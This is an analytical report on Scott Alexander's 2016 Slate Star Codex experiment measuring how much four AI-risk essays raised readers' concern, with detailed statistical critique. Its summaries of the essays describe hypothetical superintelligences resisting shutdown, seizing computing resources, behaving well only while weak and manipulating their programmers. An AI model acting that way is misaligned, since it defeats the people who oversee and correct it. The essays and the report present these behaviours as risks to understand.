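# The Slate Star Codex experiment on which AI-risk essays change minds

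## The question, the five essays and the design

In September 2016, Scott Alexander had about 3,600 readers of his blog, Slate Star Codex, read one of five essays and rate how concerned they were about AI risk. Four of the essays were about AI risk, and the fifth was an unrelated essay for comparison. Concern rose by about half a point on a ten-point scale, and roughly two-thirds of the effect remained a month later. None of the four AI-risk essays did significantly better than the others.

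AI risk here means the possibility that advanced AI causes a catastrophe for humanity, up to extinction. Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes under a pen name, had already covered the subject on his blog, Slate Star Codex. In *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), he wrote that if anybody at all had usable control over the first superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every mental task), that would be more than humanity has a right to expect. His audience was therefore large and unusually familiar with the subject. The call for participants drew 440 comments, and only about 2% of those who took part had never heard of the debate, while 60% said they knew it at least fairly well.

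Alexander explained in the invitation, Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment*, that he was drafting a persuasive essay of his own and wanted to see whether any of the many existing ones was better before promoting his. He was also curious how well persuasive essays work at all, and whether anyone can measure it. He had first asked which essay best convinced newcomers, but by the time he wrote Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, he also hoped to learn who is easiest to convince and which features make an essay convincing.

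### The argument and the essays

The case for AI risk is a chain of claims. Researchers will probably build an AI as capable as a human, perhaps within this century. That AI or its successors will then become superintelligent, possibly within about a year or less, which is called a fast takeoff. The machine will pursue whatever goals its programmers gave it, and because nobody knows how to write down everything people care about, those goals will probably conflict with ours somewhere. Humans will lose that conflict, much as lions lose to humans. A slow takeoff would leave decades to notice and fix mistakes, so the speed of the takeoff mostly affects how early people need to start working on the problem.

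Tim Urban wrote the best known of the four essays that argued this case (the active essays). His *The AI Revolution* (Urban 2015) has two parts, but Alexander names only the first in his results post, *The Road to Superintelligence*, published on 22 January 2015. This report calls it the Wait But Why essay, after Urban's blog, which Knowledge at Wharton describes as quirky and illustrated with stick figures. In *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, the charity evaluator GiveWell recommended both parts as an accessible introduction, but warned that they were highly informal and largely a layperson's summary of *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence*, Muehlhauser (2015) wrote that they were probably among the most-read introductions to the topic since a 2006 book by Ray Kurzweil.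 He agreed with them in general but corrected many details.

Urban writes as an excited convert. He opens Wait But Why's *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2015) by saying that three weeks of research had persuaded him that nothing matters more for our future. He then sorts AI into three levels: narrow systems that do one thing, such as play chess or plan a route; general systems at least as capable as a human across the board; and superintelligence. General AI is very hard to build, he says, but technology has advanced at an accelerating rate, so it may be closer than it looks. According to his recap at the start of the second part, *Our Immortality or Extinction* (Wait But Why, 2015), the first part ends with the prospect that machines will rapidly surpass human level as soon as they reach it. A participant who read only the first part therefore got the early steps of the argument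 at length and much less about its conclusion. The two parts together run to 23,532 words, according to Product Hunt.

*Superintelligence FAQ* (Alexander, 2016), Alexander's own entry, is about 8,000 words long and consists of a sceptic's questions and Alexander's answers, loosely adapted from Bostrom's book. He posted it on the forum LessWrong on 20 September, the same month as the experiment, though participants read a draft.

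Much of the *Superintelligence FAQ* concerns how quickly AI might improve. One example is an AI that does AI research, makes a breakthrough every nine days at first, and speeds up by about 10% each time. Its first breakthrough comes around 10 January. Each wait is nine-tenths of the one before, so all the waits together add up to no more than 9 / (1 − 0.9) = 90 days, and by the end of March Alexander has the machine making a breakthrough every second. He grants that following a curve like this can lead people astray and offers it as one possibility among several. A milder example is Go, where programs took about six months to go from never having beaten a professional in an even game to defeating the champion Lee Sedol. Alexander calls a jump on the scale of a year "moderate" and keeps "fast" for days or weeks. The survey asked about one year, so its question covers both moderate and fast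 jumps.

The rest of the FAQ is mostly about goals. A superintelligence told only to cure cancer might launch every nuclear missile, because killing everyone would also eliminate cancer. One told to calculate as many digits of pi as it can within a year would calculate more by seizing the world's fastest supercomputer, and more still by seizing all the others. It would also have a reason to resist anyone who tried to turn it off, because it could then calculate no more digits. Here Alexander relies on the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argues that almost any final goal leads to the same few subgoals: surviving, keeping the goal, and gaining power.

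Alexander then considers the fixes most people think of. A rule against killing gives the AI a reason to look for loopholes. An AI that behaves well in tests while it is weak may stop once it is strong enough. An AI told to cure cancer and to do what its programmer wants could find it easier to change the programmer's mind than to find a cure. Alexander would settle for an AI that understands and shares human morality, but he admits that philosophers have argued about what morality is for thousands of years without producing anything a programmer could use.

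Lyle Cantor's *Russell, Bostrom, and the Risk of AI* (the Cantor essay) was much shorter. In the comments under the results on Slate Star Codex, Cantor put it at about 20% of the length of the others, which would make it something like 1,600 words if he had the FAQ in mind. The essay is academic in style and cites Omohundro's use of John von Neumann's mathematical economics to predict how intelligent machines would behave. Cantor said he had wanted to keep readers from wondering whether the author was crazy. He presented a claim, answered the objection that most people think of first, and moved on to the next claim. He thought the hardest claim to sell was the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's idea that an AI can combine great intelligence with almost any goal, however stupid. The essay illustrates it with the paperclip maximizer, an AI that takes over the world to make paperclips. It imagines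 a reader objecting that such a clever machine would surely see that paperclips are a waste of resources, and Cantor responds by asking why it would.

Michael Cohen's *Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* names the worst outcome in its title. One participant described both it and Urban's as "not the most sober of essays", and some readers recoiled from it. The set included nothing by Eliezer Yudkowsky, probably the writer these readers most associated with the subject.

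The placebo essay, Preposterous Universe's *Maybe We Do Not Live in a Simulation* (2016), is a blog post of about 800 words by the physicist Sean Carroll. He disputes the argument that we probably live in a computer simulation because simulated people would far outnumber the rest and we should assume that we are typical. Carroll points out that a simulated civilisation has less computing power than the one simulating it, so simulations inside simulations must eventually reach a bottom level too coarse to run any of its own. By the argument's own logic, most observers live at that level, and we probably do too. This contradicts the argument's starting premise that civilisations can easily run simulations, so one of its premises must be false. Carroll mainly suspects the assumption that we are typical.

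### How the experiment worked

Alexander invited everyone to take part, especially people who knew nothing about AI risk or thought it was stupid. The last digit of each volunteer's birth date determined which essay they read: the Wait But Why essay for 0 or 1, the FAQ for 2 or 3, the Cantor essay for 4 or 5, the Cohen essay for 6 or 7, and the placebo essay for 8 or 9.

This is close to random assignment. Whether someone was born on the 14th or the 16th has no plausible connection with their views on AI, so the five groups should have started out much alike. Their expected sizes differ slightly, because an ordinary year has 78 dates ending in 0 or 1 and 71 or 72 for each of the other pairs of digits, but this does no harm.

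The main weakness is that participants could see the assignment rule. If a computer had assigned the essays, participants could not have told what the other groups were reading. Here, anyone who disliked the look of their essay could claim a different birthday or read several essays. One placebo reader mentioned deliberately avoiding the other essays so as not to spoil the results, while another commenter had clearly read most of the set, though perhaps only after answering. Nobody knows how many people read essays they weren't assigned. If many did, the groups' reading overlapped, which would tend to shrink any measured differences between the essays.

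A placebo group does everything the other participants do except receive the treatment. Carroll's readers opened the same survey, read an essay on a screen and answered the same questions about AI. If merely being asked about AI risk makes people more worried, these readers should become more worried too, and any further increase in the other groups can be attributed to the essays about AI. One commenter complained that Alexander had no group that read nothing. Without one, the experiment cannot show whether Carroll's essay had an effect of its own, though it may have had a small one. One placebo reader suspected that the essay had lowered their estimate for human-level AI, since it suggested a reason why humans might never simulate a mind. Another wondered at first whether this was the best case for AI risk anyone could find, and thought less of the case as a result. Reactions like these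 would make the essays about AI look slightly better than they were. Some people may also have known Carroll's argument already, because Alexander discussed it in *The View From Ground Level* on Slate Star Codex.

The survey came in two versions, one for surnames from A to M and one for N to Z, and only about half of the participants took a pre-test, which asked the same questions before the reading as after it. Alexander worried that the pre-test would cause anchoring, with people keeping their second answer close to their first. He also worried about demand effects, changes in answers that come from guessing what the researcher hopes to hear, because someone who remembered answering 5 would know that a 6 would please him. The worry about anchoring had some basis, since one participant later said they had deliberately used their pre-test numbers as a reference point so that their change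 of mind would show. Alexander nevertheless concluded that the pre-test had made little difference, and he combined the data. For the half without a pre-test, the evidence can only come from comparing groups on the post-test, taken straight after the reading.

To stop people from judging the author, Alexander put all five texts on his own site without names. In the post-test, 67% had no idea who had written their essay, 23% had a vague guess and about 10% were fairly sure. He gave these figures for all the essays combined, but regular readers of the blog presumably had the best chance of recognising the FAQ, whose style they knew.

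He also told participants that they could stop reading whenever they liked, because he considered holding a reader's attention part of being persuasive. Of those who submitted the survey, 70% said they finished and another 22% said they read at least half. These figures leave out anyone who got bored and closed the page, and a long or tedious essay may have lost more people that way.

Alexander chose his main outcome beforehand. It was the concern score, a 1 to 10 answer to "Overall, how concerned are you about AI risk?" Fixing it in advance mattered because he asked several questions of five groups, and with that many comparisons some difference was likely to look impressive by luck. Five secondary questions, also on a 1 to 10 scale, followed the links of the argument:

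- how likely humans are to invent human-level AI before 2100;
- how likely human-level AI is to become superintelligent within 30 years;
- how likely it is to do so within one year;
- how likely a superintelligent AI is to turn hostile to humanity;
- how likely a hostile superintelligence is to defeat humans.

The scale for these five questions ran from "very unlikely" to "very likely", so a 5 does not mean a probability of 50%, and a 1 could mean one chance in ten or one in a million. The hostility question also covered conflict with human interests, and participants had to assume that nobody would make a particular effort to prevent it. A participant could consistently answer 10 and still report little concern if they expected capable people to make that effort.

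On 20 October, in *AI Persuasion Followup Survey*, Alexander asked the same people to take a short follow-up with no essay to read. They gave the last digit of their birth date again, which put them back in their original groups. The form at first had no option for 8, which shut out half of the placebo group until the first commenter noticed. By one reader's count of the data, 3,627 people took the first survey and 2,347 took the follow-up. Alexander published the results on 24 October.

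## Did reading an essay raise concern, and did it last?

Average concern rose by 0.5 points between the pre-test and the post-test. After the reading, all five groups' average scores were between 5 and 6. The four groups that had read about AI risk scored higher than the placebo group, and the difference was statistically significant, meaning chance alone would rarely produce one that large.

### How much of the rise came from the essays

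Alexander concluded that making people read a long essay on AI risk moved their opinions by about half a point. His figures support a slightly weaker claim, because the half point is a before-and-after change, and the essays' own effect is that change minus the rise among placebo readers. Alexander never stated this difference and showed the group averages only in charts.

He reported that every group's average was between 5 and 6, so the gap between the AI readers and the placebo readers after the reading must have been less than one point. The gap was statistically significant, but with this many participants even a small one would be. If the answers had a standard deviation (a measure of how widely they spread around the average) of about 2.5 points, which is plausible on a ten-point scale, then any gap above about 0.2 points would count as significant with roughly 2,900 people in the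 active groups and 725 in the placebo group. The essays' real effect could therefore have been well under half a point.

A commenter called PedroS used the published data to post his own table of how many readers each essay had persuaded. For each active essay, between 61.9% and 64.3% of readers moved up, compared with 50.4% of placebo readers. About 5% overall moved down. He did not explain how he computed these figures, but he probably did not use the concern score alone. Anyone who moves up on a whole-number scale moves by at least one point, and Alexander mentions people who jumped by three or more. If 61% of all readers had moved up on the concern question and only 5% had moved down, the average rise would almost certainly have been more than half a point. PedroS may have added up several questions, which would make small changes easier to detect.

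Half of the placebo group became more concerned, by whatever measure Scott Alexander used, after reading an essay unrelated to AI risk. The share was 11.5 to 13.9 percentage points higher among readers of the AI essays, a difference of about one reader in eight. Their concern may also have risen further, which a count of people cannot show. Still, the placebo group's rise looks too large to credit the AI essays with the whole half-point increase.

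Several participants also complained that they did not know what the numbers meant. Gazeboist could not tell what a concern of 3 meant and admitted to generally liking the numbers 3, 7 and 8. A programmer who worried more about badly deployed software than about superintelligence could not answer the main question honestly, because a high number would have suggested the wrong worry. Another commenter, switchnode, would have preferred actual probabilities. He found that 15% to 20% of people had chosen 1 or 10 on the questions he checked, and someone already at 10 cannot report becoming more concerned.

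This vagueness makes the size of the effect hard to interpret. An average rise of half a point could mean that half of the readers moved by one point, or that one in six moved by three. A 6 on the concern score also has no agreed meaning for what a person would do or how likely they think a catastrophe is. The vagueness does not create a false difference between groups, though, because people who use the scale oddly should turn up about equally often in each.

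### Which claims people accepted

Alexander reported these average answers to the five secondary questions:

| Question | Pre-test | Post-test | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI before 2100 | 5.7 | 5.9 | +0.2 |
| Superintelligent within 30 years of human level | 7.3 | 7.3 | 0 |
| Superintelligent within one year of human level | 4.8 | 5.2 | +0.4 |
| Superintelligent AI turns hostile | 6.4 | 6.8 | +0.4 |
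| Hostile superintelligence defeats humans | 6.8 | 7.1 | +0.3 |

All the changes other than zero were significant, though these too are before-and-after figures with nothing subtracted for the placebo group.

The claims in the table with the lowest scores, both before and after reading, were that human-level AI will arrive this century and that takeoff will be fast. Alexander saw these as the weakest steps in the argument for worrying about AI risk, but he pointed out that the argument doesn't need either of them. An AI built in 2150 could be just as dangerous as one built in 2090, and a superintelligence that took twenty years to develop could still have the wrong goals. He found this encouraging, because he had expected more resistance to the claims that AI will eventually become superintelligent and that humans would lose a war against it.

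The low score for a one-year jump may overstate the doubt about sudden progress. A commenter called alexmennen gave a low number even though he thought an abrupt takeoff was likely. He reasoned that the abrupt part might begin only once AI was well above human level, and that reaching that point from human level could take more than a year.

Accepting the claims also did not guarantee concern. One commenter found four people in the data who answered 10 on human-level AI before 2100, AI hostility and human defeat, but rated their concern at 1 or 2. Another participant, whose answers were similar but less extreme, expected a hostile AI to tamper with its own reward system and crash before it did much harm, a possibility that the five questions did not cover.

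### Did newcomers move more?

Alexander could not separately study participants who had never heard of the debate because there were too few of them, so he looked at the 38% who reported "a little familiarity", about 1,000 people. Their concern rose by 0.8 points. Alexander judged that this was not very different from the average of 0.5, given the smaller sample, and concluded that their minds had changed no more than those of better-informed readers.

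Alexander was probably too cautious, because the average rise of 0.5 already includes these people. If 38% of participants rose by 0.8 and the overall average was 0.5, the other 62% must have risen by about 0.3 (0.38 × 0.8 + 0.62 × 0.3 ≈ 0.5). The less familiar readers therefore moved more than twice as far as the rest. Alexander reported no test of that gap, and his figures are rounded. But with several hundred people in each group, a difference of half a point is larger than chance usually produces.

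The essays did not necessarily work better on people who knew little about AI. These people also tended to think it less important (the correlation was 0.47, where 0 is no relationship and 1 a perfect one), so they started lower and had more room to rise. Being asked about AI risk may also have a larger effect on people who have hardly considered it. To settle this, Alexander would have needed to compare them with placebo readers who knew equally little, and he did not report that comparison.

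### A month later

By the follow-up, average concern had fallen about 0.2 points from the post-test, leaving 0.3 of the original 0.5-point rise, or 60%. Because both numbers are rounded, the share remaining could be anywhere from 44% to 73%. Alexander's own rough estimate was similar, at about two-thirds, but it excluded readers of the Cantor essay, whose larger drop he attributed to noise. All four active groups were still significantly more concerned than the placebo group. The less familiar readers showed roughly the same pattern, with more noise.

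The follow-up had a serious attrition problem, as about 35% of the people who took the first survey did not take the second. A commenter called Danielfrank asked whether some had stayed away because they found the idea of AI risk nauseating, and whether their absence could explain the apparent persuasion. Alexander replied that concern had risen between the pre-test and the post-test, which were on the same day.

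That answer works for the rise itself, because everyone who contributed to it answered both times before anybody could drop out. It doesn't help with the estimate of how long the rise lasted, because the follow-up average includes only the people who came back, and nobody knows how concerned the others were by then. If the 65% who returned were 0.3 points above where they had started and the missing 35% had slipped all the way back, the average for everyone would be about 0.2 points above the start, or 40% of the original rise. For the effect to have vanished completely, the missing people would need to have ended up more than half a point less concerned than before they read anything, which seems unlikely.

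Alexander did not describe linking each person's answers across the two surveys, and the last digit of a birth date is not enough to link them. So the follow-up average may also have shifted because a different mix of people answered. Readers who cared about AI were presumably more willing to fill in a second survey about it.

The comparison with the placebo group helps here, since keen placebo readers would also have been more likely to return. But it fails if the essays themselves influenced who came back, which was Danielfrank's worry. Even then, the direction of the error is unclear. Another commenter pointed out that people can find a subject unpleasant because they take it seriously, and if such people stayed away, the follow-up would understate the effect. Many absences surely had nothing to do with the essays. One participant said he missed the second survey because he did not read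 the blog regularly. Alexander could have checked whether each group returned at the same rate, but he did not report doing so.

### A comparison with newspaper op-eds

Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (*The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, 2018) ran a similar experiment on other topics and handled attrition better. They recruited 3,571 people (the corrected count from the paper's *Errata*) through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each participant read either one of five libertarian opinion pieces, on issues such as the flat tax, climate change and Wall Street, or nothing. The reading took two to four minutes on average.

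Readers moved towards the author's view by 0.43 to 0.92 points on a seven-point scale, compared with people who read nothing. About half of the effect remained after ten days, and it had hardly fallen further by day thirty. The researchers reached 84% of participants at ten days and 69% at thirty, and found no sign that the assigned op-ed had influenced who responded. Two of the three researchers worked at the Cato Institute, the libertarian think tank whose scholars wrote most of the op-eds, but the team had registered its main analyses in advance.

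Persistence was therefore much the same in both experiments, but the op-eds had a larger initial effect. Their average effect was 0.68 points on a seven-point scale, or about 11% of the distance from bottom to top. Alexander's essays had an effect of half a point on a ten-point scale, or less than 6% of the distance, before subtracting the placebo group's rise. The op-eds apparently moved people about twice as far, even though they took only a few minutes to read and the essays could run to thousands of words.

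Alexander's essays most likely had a smaller effect than the op-eds because his readers already knew about the subject. When Coppock and colleagues repeated the op-ed experiment on 2,181 journalists, congressional staff, financiers and other professionals, the average effect fell from 0.52 standard deviations to 0.28, according to the *Errata*. If a standard deviation on Alexander's scale was about 2.5 points, his half-point effect was 0.2 standard deviations, which is closer to the result for the professionals. Among the Mechanical Turk participants, the op-ed on climate change had the weakest effect of the five, and most of them had presumably already heard that debate.

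### Politeness, reminding and other explanations

Some of the gap between the AI readers and the placebo readers could be a demand effect. The commenter suntzuanime pointed out that participants could easily tell an essay about AI risk from the placebo, and suspected that some had given higher answers out of politeness to someone trying to convince them. He wondered whether the result would hold up if someone "less beloved" than Alexander ran the study. At least one participant, the commenter sconn, had felt this pressure, believing that some increase was obligatory because an unchanged score would look like a refusal to listen to argument.

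Alexander answered that half of the sample had taken no pre-test and so had no earlier number to raise. As suntzuanime replied, the problem remains, because a polite reader can pick a higher number without remembering a lower one. Pre-tests seem to matter little, though. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, which draws on samples totalling 13,163 US adults, found that asking a question beforehand slightly shrinks the measured effect. Any distortion from Alexander's pre-test therefore probably made the essays look a little weaker.

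His stronger answer was that placebo readers kept telling him they did not understand what their essay had to do with AI risk, so they had evidently not recognised it as a placebo. The invitation on Slate Star Codex had told everyone to expect "somebody's essay explaining AI risk". A reader who believed this about Carroll's post was under much the same pressure to appear persuaded as everyone else. Comparing the groups cancels out that pressure, but only for readers who were fooled. One placebo reader found the trick obvious and, relieved at not having to think, repeated the pre-test answers from memory. Readers like that lower the placebo average and make the AI essays look more persuasive than they were.

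Research on other surveys suggests that politeness is usually a small problem. In *Demand effects in survey experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2019) repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 participants and told some of them what the researchers hoped to find. This did not change the results, and even paying people to give the hoped-for answers had no consistent effect. A review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem.

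These findings may not carry over to a blog, however. *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) discusses the researcher Sood's argument that demand effects fail to appear because paid participants barely notice what they are told. Alexander's participants were unpaid volunteers, most of whom finished a long essay as a favour to a writer they liked. Their politeness should affect their answers less a month later, with no essay in front of them. By then one participant, sconn, had forgotten the original answers, although others were sure they would remember their essay even after a year.

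The experiment had no group that read nothing, so Carroll's essay may have had an effect of its own. The op-ed experiment offers partial reassurance. Coppock and colleagues compared the readers of each op-ed with people who had read nothing and with people who had read about something else, and got similar results. Of the 20 possible effects of op-eds on views about unrelated subjects, only two were significant, and they pointed in opposite directions. But Carroll's essay was about simulated minds, which are more closely related to AI than op-ed subjects such as Amtrak and the flat tax are to each other.

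The commenter Salem doubted that the essays' arguments had raised concern. Because all four essays had about the same effect, he thought they had probably just brought AI risk to the front of people's minds. The similarity is weak evidence for this, because the essays make largely the same argument and would also have similar effects if that argument persuaded people. Concern did rise more than agreement with any of the five claims, which would fit essays that made the danger more vivid but not much more believable, but the units are too vague for that comparison to be strong evidence.

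How long the effect lasted is a better test of whether the essays informed readers or only reminded them. Coppock (2017), in *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*, proposed that the effect of a reminder fades quickly while the effect of new information lasts. Coppock and colleagues explained their own results this way, attributing the half of the effect that disappeared within ten days mostly to reminding and the half that stayed mostly to information. A month after reading Alexander's essays, readers were still more concerned than the placebo group. If the essays had only reminded people, the two groups should have been level by then, since the follow-up questions reminded everyone equally. The larger rise among readers less familiar with the topic is also consistent with the essays informing people, because those readers had the most to learn.

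Reminding people about AI risk could still have had a lasting indirect effect if an essay led them to notice AI in the news or read more about it. One participant commented under Alexander's call for the follow-up that he had bought and read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* after the first survey. He found it overwrought and not very convincing.

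## Did it matter which essay people read?

Alexander found no significant difference between the four active essays on the concern score or on any step in the argument, even though the essays stressed different steps. He wrote on Slate Star Codex that the groups' averages "differed markedly", but he was describing a chart that, as he pointed out, had a shortened vertical axis, which makes small gaps look large.

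### How big a difference could the experiment have missed?

The experiment may have been too small to separate real differences between the essays from luck, so the result does not show that they were equally good. The following calculation is only an illustration and again assumes about 725 readers per essay and a standard deviation of 2.5 points.

A different 725 readers would have produced a slightly different average, and the standard error measures how much such results vary. For the difference between two groups, it is 2.5 × √(2/725), or about 0.13 points. A measured gap counts as significant if it is larger than 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.26 points. If the true difference were exactly 0.26, the measured gap would fall below that threshold half the time by chance. Researchers usually want 80% statistical power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. That requires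 a true difference of 2.8 standard errors, or about 0.37 points. Four essays make six pairs, and testing all six increases the chance of a false alarm. The standard correction for this raises the required true difference to about 0.46 points.

These are large gaps for essays that raised concern by half a point at most. If one essay had been twice as effective as another, raising concern by 0.4 points rather than 0.2, an experiment of this size would have detected the difference only about one time in three. Detecting a gap of 0.1 points with 80% power would take about 9,800 readers per essay, or more than 39,000 in total. Even if all four groups had read the same essay, their highest and lowest averages would typically have been about 0.2 points apart.

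Alexander may have been able to detect smaller differences between the essays by comparing how much each reader's answers changed. People who start at 7 usually finish near 7, so measuring change removes most of the variation between people. If answers before and after reading had a correlation of 0.9, the roughly 360 readers per essay who took the pre-test would be enough to detect a gap of about 0.23 points. He did not say whether he compared the essays this way.

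The experiment was even worse at detecting differences between the essays on the separate steps. Five questions and six pairs of essays make 30 comparisons, and correcting for that many raises the smallest detectable gap to about 0.52 points. The average answer to these questions never moved by more than 0.4 points. So if Urban's readers had changed their minds mainly about timing and Cantor's mainly about goals, Alexander would probably have missed it. He was a little surprised to see no such pattern. He wondered whether people who became more worried in general had then raised their answers at every step, but he thought the data were too noisy to tell.

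### Alexander's recommendation

Alexander still reached a tentative recommendation by elimination. His own FAQ was "somewhat underrepresented" among the readers whose concern rose by three points or more. The Cantor essay's effect had shrunk the most by the follow-up. Some readers said the Cohen essay repelled them. That left the Wait But Why essay, and he concluded that "you might as well just send people" that one, but warned that he might be overinterpreting noise.

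The warning was justified, because Alexander looked at large jumps only after finding no clear difference between the essays in average concern, the outcome he had planned to use. Jumps can be measured only for people who took the pre-test. If one in twenty of them jumped by three points, that would be about 18 people per essay, and chance alone could easily change that number to 14 or 22.

A commenter called Michael_S asked whether Alexander favoured large jumps because people act only after a big change of mind. If so, an essay that makes a few people very worried could be worth more than one that makes many people slightly more worried. But when two essays have the same average effect, the one with more large jumps must have had a smaller average effect on its other readers. By PedroS's count, 7.2% of Wait But Why readers moved down, against about 4.5% for each of the other active essays,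 although the difference may be only ten people. Michael_S suggested that future experiments measure action directly, for instance by giving readers the chance to donate.

The case against the Cantor essay is inconsistent, because Alexander dismissed its drop over the month as noise and then counted it against the essay. A commenter, Sonata Green, also pointed out that in the follow-up chart the Cantor group was further from the other active groups than from the placebo group, and asked how the smaller gap could be significant if the larger one was noise. One possible answer is that Alexander had planned the comparison with the placebo but noticed the drop only afterwards, and a surprise picked out of several results needs stronger evidence. But he did not make that argument in his post, and the groups were probably similar enough in size that Green's question deserves an answer.

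Cantor's defence was that his essay had done only slightly worse than the others at about a fifth of the length. It takes between six and seven minutes to read at 250 words a minute, while the FAQ takes about half an hour. Cantor's essay could be the best of the four for someone who wants to send a busy friend just one. But Cantor assumes that the extra length of the others did some of the persuading. If most of any essay's effect comes in the first few pages, a shortened FAQ might do just as well, and Alexander did not test one.

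The evidence against Cohen's essay is hard to check. Cohen looked for readers it had repelled and found only people complaining about Urban's Wait But Why essay. A participant called gathaung explained that the complaints about Cohen's essay were in the survey's free-text box, which Alexander had removed before publishing the data. In the public comments, PedroS thought readers loathed Urban's essay most. If complaints are a reason to reject an essay, they count against Urban's at least as much as Cohen's.

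Readers' fondness for Alexander's style makes the essays harder to rank. When Danielfrank congratulated him on outscoring Urban, Alexander replied that he had done better on one measure and worse on others, none of it significantly, among people "heavily selected for liking my writing". His FAQ might therefore do worse than Urban's essay with other readers. But suntzuanime pointed out that most of Alexander's readers had already seen the FAQ's arguments, while Urban's approach was newer to them, so the FAQ may also have persuaded them less than it would persuade others.

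The same audience may have been unusually hard on Cantor. The commenter jaimeastorga2000 told him that people who enjoy Alexander's writing are unlikely to enjoy academic prose. Cantor said that his essay had reached the front page of Hacker News, a forum for programmers, and had done well in Reddit's programming and philosophy sections. That attention suggests the style has an audience, but it doesn't show whether the essay changed anyone's mind.

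The experiment gives almost no reason to prefer Urban's essay, but recommending it does little harm, since the essays may well be about equally persuasive.

### What readers said about the essays

The comments are also evidence, and they are much less even than the scores. Many of the complaints about the Wait But Why essay concerned its graphs. In a comment under the invitation on Slate Star Codex, Alex Zavoluk pointed out that one graph showed computing power curving upward on a logarithmic scale. Each step up such a scale multiplies the quantity by the same factor, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. An upward curve means the growth rate is itself increasing, which is a much stronger claim. Autolykos thought a straight line would have fitted the data better. He already agreed with most of the essay's message, but lost so much trust in its author that he did not change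 his views at all.

Others objected to the way Urban extrapolates. Yokohama Mike, already sceptical, was less convinced after reading the essay. Urban compares the present with 1750, and Mike replied that comparing it with 1980 would make progress look much slower. Deiseach complained that some graphs plotted "human progress" with no units. The footnote links were also broken in the copy Alexander used for the experiment, and one participant stopped reading when they discovered this.

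Galle called Cantor's essay, the shortest of the four, "long, wordy, and dry", and jaimeastorga2000 gave up in the second paragraph. Rebecca Friedman felt that the essay relied on important people being worried, when an outsider cannot tell whether a writer has picked the few experts who agree with him. She stopped reading at the paperclip objection because Cantor presented it as her own view and she had never held it. Cantor thought the passage might still work well on readers who did hold it, but he agreed that telling readers what they think was rude and "probably a habit worth breaking".

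Cohen had put the most uncertain parts of the argument at the start, and Spookykou found him too confident about them. Spookykou also thought it odd for a human to describe in detail how a superintelligence would carry out its plans. Gathaung thought the jokes and pictures implied that readers could not concentrate. Cohen apologised for being condescending. He also pointed out that Alexander's copy left out the pages on Cohen's website that answer common objections. This probably made little difference, since by Cohen's count his home page had 349 visits after the results appeared, and no page answering an objection had more than 16.

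The FAQ had more admirers, but some readers criticized it. A reader called baconbacon gave up about a third of the way through, calling it a scare tactic. The FAQ mentions that Elon Musk gave $10 million to work on AI risk, and baconbacon estimated that this was about 0.1% of his fortune and hardly a sign of alarm. Anonymous Bosch asked why a machine clever enough to manipulate people would lack common sense. Alexander replied that a superintelligence would know what common sense recommends, but would have no reason to follow it if doing so didn't serve its goals.

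Comments like these are useful for finding particular faults. One person who understands logarithmic scales can show that a graph is wrong, which no average score would have revealed. But the comments are poor evidence of how common a reaction is. Only a few dozen of the roughly 3,600 participants publicly praised or criticised a particular essay, people with strong feelings were presumably more likely to do so, and a few of them wrote a great deal. Deiseach, one of the most prolific, first called Cohen's essay the worst of the set, then apologised to him because she had meant Urban's.

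Liking an essay is also different from being persuaded by it. Deiseach found Cantor's writing clear and well organised, but it did not convince her. PedroS could not understand how Urban's essay had any positive effect, though his own table showed that most of its readers had moved up.

An essay can also influence readers in ways that the scores and complaints don't capture. Cohen, who commented under the invitation as Coco, had first learned about AI risk from Urban's Wait But Why essay about a year earlier. Its talk of exponential growth put him off, as it did others, and it did not make him particularly concerned. His concern score might hardly have moved if he had been surveyed that day, but the essay did persuade him that the subject deserved another hour of reading. A paper by Bostrom then convinced him to take AI risk seriously, and he eventually wrote his own essay because none of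 the existing introductions satisfied him.

### Persuasiveness and accuracy

Some readers objected to choosing essays by how well they persuade. Bugmaster found the experiment "vaguely unsettling" and feared that people worried about AI were giving up on convincing others and starting to influence them directly, as a religion might. Another commenter under the results on Slate Star Codex pointed out that a small persuasive effect is useful only if AI risk deserves the concern and harmful if it doesn't. This commenter also suspected that essays for almost any position would have persuaded readers just as much.

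All four active essays argued for worrying about AI, so the experiment can't show whether an essay on the other side would have been as persuasive. A reader called Reasoner asked what the most persuasive essay against worrying was. Including one would have been a useful check. If it had lowered concern as much as the others raised it, the changes in readers' views would be little evidence of which side had the better arguments.

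Commenters had a similar dispute under the invitation on Slate Star Codex. One objected that writing persuasively about AI risk does not make the risk any more real. Aegeus replied that a sign saying a bridge is out does not change the bridge either, but it does change what drivers do. Deiseach answered that such a sign looks like a prank if there was never a bridge. Aegeus is right that a true warning is worth making persuasive, but nobody can learn whether a warning is true by testing how persuasive it is.

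Readers of the Wait But Why essay found a misleading graph in it, but the essay scored about as well as the others, so someone who chose essays by their scores alone would have had no reason to fix it. The risk of inaccuracy probably grows when people optimise harder for persuasion. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that the techniques that made AI models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Those models were holding long conversations full of information, which is very different from choosing between four finished essays, but in both cases judging only by persuasion does nothing to keep the content accurate.

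People argued about this again online in 2022, after a small survey of which introductions to AI risk AI researchers preferred. One participant suggested starting with points that fit what researchers already believe and letting the more surprising implications emerge later. Another was alarmed because the technique works just as well for false conclusions as for true ones. The first replied that he had never proposed saying anything untrue, and that he would be happy for people who dismissed AI risk to use the same approach on him. If everyone used it, he expected the most truthful arguments to win. A third added that writers can improve tone, timing and length without being dishonest.

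This reply works well for much of what readers disliked in 2016. Cantor could stop telling readers what they think, and Cohen could cut some jokes, without making either essay less true. Urban could correct his graph, which would make his essay more accurate and, for readers like Autolykos, more persuasive. The order of an argument needs more care, because a writer can mislead people with true sentences by holding back the doubtful steps until they have agreed to everything else. Even a well-meaning writer can miss mistakes, so someone who knows the subject has to check the essay line by line, as Muehlhauser did with Urban's.

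## Later tests on other audiences

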